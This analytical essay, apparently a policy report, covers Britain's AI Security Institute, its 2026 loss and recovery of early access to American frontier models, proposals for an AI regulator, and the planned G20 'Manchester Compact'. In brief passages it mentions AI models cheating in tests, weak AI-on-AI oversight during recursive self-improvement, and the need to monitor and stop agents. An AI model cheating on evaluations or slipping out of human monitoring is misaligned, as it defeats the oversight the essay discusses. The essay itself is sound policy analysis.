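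Security experts widely cited the Mythos findings, but it is harder to show that other governments used them. A ministry in Paris or Tokyo had strong reason to, since it had no access of its own and AISI's was the only non-American government assessment.

British ministers made use of the episode. In May one told the Commons, in an exchange published by Westminster Brief, that AISI was "one of the only labs in the world" to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. On 16 June a minister told the Lords, in *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), that the institute had been among a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. In reply, a peer brought up Donald Trump, who had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act on an American order about its models.

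### Washington begins to control releases

The order was an export control, which restricts what a company may supply to foreigners. Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, reported for CNN that the order led Anthropic to pull both Mythos and Fable. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, said the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

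In July, Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warned in the committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain could lose access to important technologies "at the whim" of its partners. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026) linked the warning to the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The committee was concerned with the whole economy, but AISI was more exposed than most users because it wanted models that weren't yet on sale.

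In August American controls became more systematic. Officials met technology companies to finalise a pre-release security review for advanced models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the organisations on their early-access lists. CNBC cited two unnamed sources, and the White House maintained that participation was voluntary. By the end of the summer, a British institute might need the consent of both the company and the US government for early access to an American model.

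### The dispute, by date

**1 September.** Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, an updated version of the model AISI had tested in April. AISI did not get it.

On 7 September, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and science, complained to Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, about the institute's response to a meeting request. Byrne wrote that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute, waited almost two months for a reply, and then been given a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He wanted an answer by 15 September.

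De Zoete disclosed in a letter to Byrne that month that Anthropic had told the institute Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Ross Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* both quote from the letter. De Zoete stressed that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. His letter is the best evidence of any loss of access, because he signed it, but it concerns only one model from one company.

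On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the American government had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters in CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request reportedly came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

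The American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of Astra before release, unless the Americans had finished their own review in time or the policy had exceptions. As the official described it, the policy delays British access until the American review is finished, rather than banning it permanently. But if the developer releases the model as soon as the review ends, the delay can keep AISI from testing it before release, much as a ban would.

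*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, in Business Standard, reports that another unnamed source, a British official, confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September. On the record, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, but said that AISI "continues to work closely" with the American government and both companies. The story therefore rested on two or three unnamed people, since Bloomberg's official could have been Politico's "person familiar". At least one of them worked for each government, so the request was probably not invented.

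On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind about Britain's testing of AI models. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* relays the Telegraph's explanation that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for the change. LBC also attributes the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 to the White House's request. This is plausible, but the published accounts don't date the request, and Anthropic had launched the model more than three weeks before Politico's story. The controls reported in August could also explain the loss.

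In a speech in London on 12 October, Narayan confirmed that AISI's scientists were evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said Britain had worked with the American government to "retain" early access, which implies that Britain had never lost it. According to Bloomberg's report in NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he also credited a recent summit with King Charles for helping to secure the breakthrough. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country that depends on other people's technology has to be realistic about how long any agreement will hold.

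Narayan's one example, Gemini, is an odd choice because Google makes it, and Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. His statement is good evidence that AISI was testing a new American model, but it doesn't show that either of those two companies had resumed sending theirs. They may have, since he did not list all the models, and he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest ones. It is still unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

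Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is exactly the time between the stories in Politico and the Telegraph. AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days when the Telegraph published. It may have lost nothing else, if no other company had a model ready to share then.

### Whether dependence rules out stewardship

If other countries rely on Britain to examine dangerous models before release, they also rely on Britain having access to those models. Another government can end that access without consulting them. On this argument, Britain seems to have promised other countries a service that it cannot guarantee.

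The argument assumes that a steward must control the tools of the job, which is too strict as a general rule. Nuclear inspectors can look after the inspection system on other countries' behalf, even though they can't enter a power station unless the state lets them in. But the state has usually signed an agreement to admit them, so everyone can see when it breaks its word. AISI's agreements with companies don't bind the American government, and Britain had no treaty to cite when access to Mythos 5.1 failed.

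Dependence may also affect what Britain is willing to say. An institute that fears losing access has a reason to soften its criticism of a developer, and ministers have a reason to stay quiet about an American decision. The government's careful wording in September and October may have been ordinary diplomacy with an ally, and there is no sign that AISI changed a finding. But countries that can't see the model themselves have to trust that it didn't, which is a more awkward problem than a few missed weeks.

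Access returned quickly after a minister lobbied Washington and apparently got his way, so American officials must have seen some value in British testing, or at least little harm. But even a short interruption can make AISI miss an entire evaluation. AISI published on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced it, and by the time of the Telegraph's story Mythos 5.1 had been in use for almost six weeks. The reversal shows that Britain has influence in Washington, but it has to use that influence again each time access is interrupted.

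AISI can test open models without depending on Washington, because it can download them to its own machines and the developers can't take them back. The American review doesn't cover open models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Chinese companies release many of them, so testing them becomes more important as more people adopt them. The network's published exercises show how much institutes can learn about testing from models that anyone can run.

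AISI usually gets an open model at the same time as everybody else, so it can warn people about a danger but can't get the developer to fix the model before copies circulate. The leading models are also mostly closed. The International AI Safety Report put open models less than a year behind them in late 2025, so tests of open models may reveal only current dangers when ministers need to know about those expected next year. Any competent laboratory can also run these tests, which is good for the countries that need them but makes Britain less distinctive.

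The reply that Britain has its own tools and methods is stronger. No American decision could delete Inspect, AISI's free testing program, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that evaluators in the United States use it too. AISI's staff would also keep their skills if they lost access to American models. The Report's secretariat, the coordination of the Network and the existing research grants don't depend on early access to models, so the argument from dependence doesn't apply to most of what Britain kept after the summits.

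However, testers' skills go stale without access to new models. A tester who has worked only with last year's models may not know how to bring out the abilities of a new one, or may not notice if it cheats in a new way. Early access is also one of the few attractions AISI can offer researchers who could earn far more at a company. AISI could keep its expertise through a month without access, but probably not through several years.

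Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on its privileged relationships. They suggest it help build a British industry of companies that check AI systems, partly by setting the standards such companies would have to meet to work on critical infrastructure. They also want it to do more research on neglected technical problems, such as how to identify an AI agent and trace its actions. Because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers, they think other countries might accept it as an honest broker in that work. These are sensible ways to prepare for another interruption, but they would not replace the evaluation of Mythos, which was valuable because nobody else outside America could do it.

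The government's answer is to develop more technology at home. In June the minister in the Lords cited £1.6 billion of investment, with £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. This may make Britain a more valuable partner, but it won't help AISI test an American model. Even if a British developer succeeded, the institute would still need other developers' permission to see their work.

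### Proposals for a law

Putting AISI "on a statutory footing" can mean two things. One is making it a statutory body, as Labour had promised, which would make it harder for ministers to reshape by announcement but wouldn't oblige developers to hand over anything. The other is creating a legal power to demand models from developers, which a body other than AISI could hold.

In January 2026, according to Westminster Brief, the government's position was that existing regulators would oversee AI with the help of AISI's findings. Critics replied that findings have little effect if no one can enforce them. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for a model's release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In September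 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a single independent oversight body that could impose sanctions.

Byrne's committee produced the most detailed proposal. The committee began a long-term inquiry on 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech, by hearing former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and questioned AISI last. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the session. The companies told the MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but they use different thresholds for safety and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

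The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps in British law, the second of which is the lack of statutory powers for access to models. The committee praises AISI but points out that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It also does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when AISI thinks a model is more dangerous than they do.

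The remedy would be an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access. The regulator could pause risky training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service already in use.

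Keeping the regulator separate from AISI makes sense because companies may tell the institute about a weakness more readily if it can't fine them. A separate regulator could still demand a model from a company that refused to cooperate, and AISI's staff could test it. The drawback is that another public body would compete for the same few specialists.

Jurisdiction is the bigger problem. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies develop most of the advanced models, outside Britain's legal reach. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give companies that want British customers a reason to comply. But this would do little about models that companies use only in their own laboratories, and companies could launch late in Britain or not at all.

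A British law would also work better against a reluctant company than against the White House. If Washington forbade Anthropic to share a model and Britain ordered it to, the company would have to break American law or give up its British sales. It would almost certainly obey its own government. The law might still help indirectly, because blocking British testing would then cost American companies money. But it might equally provoke Trump, who dislikes foreign regulation of American technology. In September the obstacle was reportedly a request from the White House, so the proposed power would not have solved the problem that made it seem urgent.

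The bill could still protect AISI from a developer that stopped cooperating, which no agreement now prevents, and give somebody the power to act on what AISI finds. The committee also wants an international agreement, and has asked ministers to include model access in their objectives for the G20. Only an arrangement that included the United States could deal with a refusal from Washington.

By convention the government has two months to answer a select committee, so its formal reply was not due until January 2027. Burnham came closest to answering on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee of Commons committee chairs. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wanted independent experts to be able to check how developers manage the risks of their models. But he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluations,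 much the same voluntary arrangement as before.

Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Britain can freely lend them staff and software, but it will need the developer's consent, and perhaps Washington's, to answer their questions about an unreleased American model.

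## Britain's return to agenda-setting through the G20

Burnham made that offer as the next president of the G20, whose members include the United States, China and India. The presidency rotates, so Britain would have had it in 2027 even without AISI. But the president can choose the main subject, and Burnham has chosen AI safety. He wants the G20's leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on it in November 2027. The work Britain kept after Bletchley may have influenced his choice, and it supplies much of what he can offer.

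### From "middle powers" to the United Nations

In April 2026, soon after AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos model, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, offered to work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes her as saying that many countries were "extremely interested in working with us" because of AISI's work. She added that the offer should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States, where five companies control about 70% of the world's computing power for AI.

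Some of this cooperation followed. AISI announced a closer partnership with Australia's institute in May and published a joint statement with Germany on 30 June. The testing guidance Kendall promised for July also appeared on time. But France, Canada and Australia already belonged to the Network, so the main addition was Germany, which was not a member in its own right. Kendall's offer is still good evidence that AISI's work gave Britain some influence, although that evidence relies on her own account of other countries' interest. Middle powers can share methods and staff, but they can't make rules for American companies.

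By September AI had become a bigger political issue. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His colleague Jacob Coxon had just resigned with a similar warning. In the Commons, the Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, asked Burnham about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD asking for a treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

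On 22 September Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would make AI central to Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He wanted "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. He argued that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). King Charles had convened a meeting on AI the week before.

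The fullest account of the speech is *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), from the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker in a divided world, but he also announced an AI partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure. The partnership may make American officials more willing to listen to him and Chinese officials less willing.

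Burnham's example was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it set up small working groups to agree principles that each country then put into practice. That method suits a technical subject, and AISI's staff could contribute a lot to such groups. But the 2008 crisis affected most members directly, and they already had financial regulators who could carry out what the groups agreed. Few members have a leading AI developer, and Britain has no regulator that can require developers to submit AI models for testing.

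The next day the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung would step back as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI at the end of the month, for personal reasons. She would take on two new advisory roles, and the government promised to appoint a successor "in due course". Burnham needed a new adviser as preparations for the G20 began.

### The institute's letter

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable system, which builds the next, without human involvement. They considered it highly uncertain whether this would happen. But companies were already using AI to build their next models, and the directors had evidence that this was speeding up the work.

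The business magazine Inc. Russia summarises that evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was managing AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet seen a new model developed without human involvement.

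The directors argued that partial automation could be dangerous too. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, a company will have to leave some of the checking to other AI systems, which may miss a mistake that then affects the next model. Companies also use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them, so governments can be slow to learn what AI can do. The directors wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", The Straits Times reported.

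They acknowledged weaknesses in their case. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures were also estimates by the developers, who may have reasons to make their AI look productive. Six days of an agent's work may also be worth much less than six days of a researcher's. The figures are good evidence that companies are using AI far more in their research, but weaker evidence of how much faster that research is going.

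On 30 November, Burnham read the Liaison Committee two passages from the letter. A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributes to the institute the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". But the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) and the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) both show this as Burnham's own remark, made between the two quotations. Burnham was therefore more definite about that prospect than the directors were in the passages he read.

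He also told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, so November's reports could number in the dozens or the thousands. Organisations may also have become quicker to suspect AI and report it. But the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had enabled, had taken benefit services offline only days earlier.

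### Whether AISI or the G20 gave Britain its chance

Burnham had made his G20 pledge more than two months before he received the letter, so the letter can't have put AI on the agenda. It probably made the plan more urgent and gave him an authority to cite. Burnham said his statement to MPs also came out of conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, including Anthropic. Some people at the companies had told him that governments needed to intervene.

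LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet but was now extremely relieved that he had. He credited the minister, Kanishka Narayan, with raising everyone's understanding of AI. He also praised Rishi Sunak for establishing AISI, which he called "a global asset".

The United States had both the G20 presidency and its own testing institute in 2026, but Donald Trump dismissed the need for international guardrails. So a country can have both and still not lead on AI safety if its leader doesn't want to. If the 2027 presidency had gone to a country without an institute like AISI, it could have announced the same goal but would have needed someone else to write the standards and explain the tests.

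The rotation of the G20 presidency therefore matters most. Without it, Burnham would still have had the letter and the cyberattack, but would have had to persuade another country to take up the cause or rely on Kendall's middle powers. The events of the summer and autumn gave him a reason to use the presidency for AI. AISI made his plan more specific, and more credible than a similar promise from a government with no experience of testing models.

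### What the four guardrails would require

10 Downing Street sets out the compact's four guardrails in fewer than 80 words. Burnham described them to MPs as the start of a conversation, and governments would have to settle nearly all the detail.

Under the first guardrail, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers would have to monitor their systems, including the agents they use in their own laboratories, and be able to stop them. Governments would have to decide how much proof of control is enough, and on a loose interpretation companies would only have to try their best. A strict interpretation would prevent them from building much more capable systems until safety techniques improved, because AISI's directors have no reliable evidence that today's techniques would work on such systems. Burnham has not said which interpretation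 he means, or how much of the research on a new model a company may leave to AI. Some reporting has blurred the idea further. LBC reported that users should be able to tell the AI that it has gone wrong, which would be much easier to arrange than letting people detect and correct failures.

**Transparency** would require developers to tell governments and the public what they know about the risks and to report incidents quickly. Governments would need an office to receive the reports and an agreement on sharing them with other countries. No one has yet defined an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. By contrast, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the British government plans to pass, would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Reporting would also have to cover models that companies use only internally, or governments would miss the ones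 that most worry AISI's directors.

Byrne asked Burnham whether the companies would accept Burnham's principles. He raised a recent case in which Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence published by an outside evaluator on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the industry were worried about the pace of development, but he didn't address the redactions. An agreement on transparency would have to specify what a company can keep secret and who decides.

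The third guardrail is independent checking of how developers manage their risks. Burnham told MPs that the experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", although his office left this out of its written version. Developers would have to give the experts access to models, records and staff. Governments would have to decide who chooses and pays the experts, and what happens if they find something alarming. The checks would also need common standards, since each developer now decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. After the dispute over access in September, they would need Washington's agreement as well as the companies'.

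Under Burnham's fourth principle, which he calls "AI for good", the public should be confident that AI benefits them, and developers should build it for science and medicine and keep it away from "bad actors". This is the vaguest of the four, because no developer can guarantee public confidence. The part about bad actors could be demanding, however. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate these models "in the hands of good actors". Nobody can control who downloads an open model, so a strict rule might end the release of the most capable ones, many of which Chinese companies publish. Burnham has not said whether he intends this, or who would decide which actors are bad.

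None of the four guardrails deals with jobs, although at the UN Burnham had recalled the suffering of workers in the first industrial revolution, when, he said, things got much worse before they improved. He has left open whether the compact would be a treaty or a political declaration, and what would happen to a country that broke it. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*, from the United Arab Emirates, points out that the compact remains a British proposal and binds nobody. The newspaper adds that the plan is meant to set agreed limits on risk, not to stop AI development.

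### Standards, staff and money

The government's first planned step is for AISI to publish "details on new international standards for discussion" before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, where the United States will hand over the presidency. According to Inc. Russia, the directors promised in their letter to produce draft voluntary standards for the industry within weeks. The drafts are to cover the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. When Burnham addressed the MPs on 30 November, both the meeting and the standards were still to come.

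The word "international" is premature because a British institute can only propose standards to other countries. AISI had already published technical guidance in October on gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models, as *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported, but it did so before making this promise.

It is unclear how the new standards will relate to the guidance that the Network agreed in July. The G20 would bring in China and India, which are outside the Network, but it does not include Network members Kenya and Singapore, a leader of the joint tests. If AISI takes its standards straight to the G20, it may bypass Singapore, one of its most useful partners. Consulting the Network first could avoid this and would be a sensible use of Britain's role as coordinator.

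Burnham's plan to offer AISI's expertise to other countries also has no published terms. Burnham has offered the institute's help to the AI companies too. Its roughly 100 technical staff can't do much for a dozen governments while also testing new models and writing standards. A few weeks of training and a copy of Inspect might help a small country's institute considerably, but would not enable it to check a frontier developer's claims.

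At home, Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, set up to unlock AI's opportunities while managing it safely. These aims may conflict, for example if a company threatens to invest elsewhere because of a testing requirement. With the Prime Minister as chair, the committee should at least be able to settle such disputes quickly.

The Budget's £500 million is harder to assess because the announcement doesn't say how it will be divided or how many years it covers. According to 10 Downing Street, the money will pay for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. If AISI received a fifth of it in a single year, its annual budget would more than double, but most of the money could just as easily go to protecting hospitals' computers. The announcement doesn't mention funding for the International AI Safety Report, the Network,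 alignment grants or G20 diplomacy.

Downing Street says the £500 million comes on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. AISI itself got £240 million in 2025, so that figure and the £200 million probably count different things. The government had also promised the institute £120 million in October, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the £500 million includes it. Adding these sums together could count some money twice.

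### American and Chinese agreement

Burnham can't get a joint text without Trump, who will be difficult to persuade. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Associated Press reported. Burnham has tried not to provoke him. Speaking to MPs, he referred to "guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase", and said that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom.

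American companies may be more persuasive than British ministers. OpenAI wants to report dangerous incidents to the US government, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. In a second essay in November, he proposed that legislation include risk assessments, audits and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. On the day of Burnham's statement, Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. But companies that want rules in Washington won't necessarily accept international ones, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that even a company that argues for oversight limits its openness.

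China has a stronger record of taking part. It signed the Bletchley Declaration and has a nominee on the Report's advisory panel. But it might distrust standards drafted by a British institute that works closely with Washington, and a rule against open models could hurt its companies. Al Bayan calls the rivalry between China and the United States the main difficulty for Burnham's plan, and Brookings described a widening divide between the two after the summer's AI meetings.

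The G20 could perhaps agree on the guardrails as now worded, because a government could sign them and change very little. Governments would start to disagree once the text set a reporting deadline, listed what evaluators may see, or defined the level of risk at which a company has to stop. Burnham may therefore have to choose between a text that everyone signs and one that would affect what companies do.

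Britain will also face competition from other meetings. The AI summit in Geneva takes place five months before the Manchester meeting and also has safety among its priorities. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York, includes the many countries outside the G20. If governments agree on a different definition of an incident at each meeting, a developer could choose the one it prefers.

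The American-Chinese dialogue is a more serious rival. Mint's columnist expected no fruitful talk of safety when Trump met Xi Jinping in September. The two governments then announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the subject, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments could settle the most dangerous questions without Britain. They could also make Burnham's task easier, because the G20 could extend to other countries any rule the two had already accepted.

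### Whether the plan comes too late

The Manchester summit is set for 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK, almost a year after Burnham's statement. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's finding that, by February 2026, the length of cyber tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling in under five months. If it kept doubling every five months, it would grow more than fivefold in a year (2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3). The strongest models released since February have improved faster than that. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait for the summit and wants work to begin immediately. The Week said his timetable might change dramatically, given how much had changed in his first four months in office.

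The compact would also do less than some people had wanted before Burnham announced his plan, as it would ban nothing. PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* argued in July that Britain must prepare for the possibility that even the makers of the most advanced systems can't reliably control them. The treaty Jones proposed earlier in September would go further than a declaration, but a treaty usually takes longer to negotiate and would still need American consent.

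The most practical criticism concerns Britain's own laws. The government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). But Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, thinks the government should now keep that promise. He argues that in 2024 the case for regulation depended heavily on what AI might one day be able to do, and that AI can now do it. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

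Ministers could pass a domestic law on reporting incidents while seeking agreement through the G20. The government has a reasonable argument for waiting, since a British law could not compel an American company to defy Washington, and rules that differ between countries are awkward for everyone. But a reporting law would not require Trump's approval, and it would give the other G20 members a worked example with a definition and a deadline. Without such a law, Burnham will be asking them to accept duties that Britain has not itself imposed on companies.

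Mint's columnist, among others, thinks Britain is well placed, arguing that AISI has a record of testing the latest systems, no commercial conflicts of interest and a useful distance from Silicon Valley. These are good reasons for other governments to trust AISI's evidence about a model, but they will help less in getting Trump and Xi to sign the same text. That will depend more on what each thinks he would give up.
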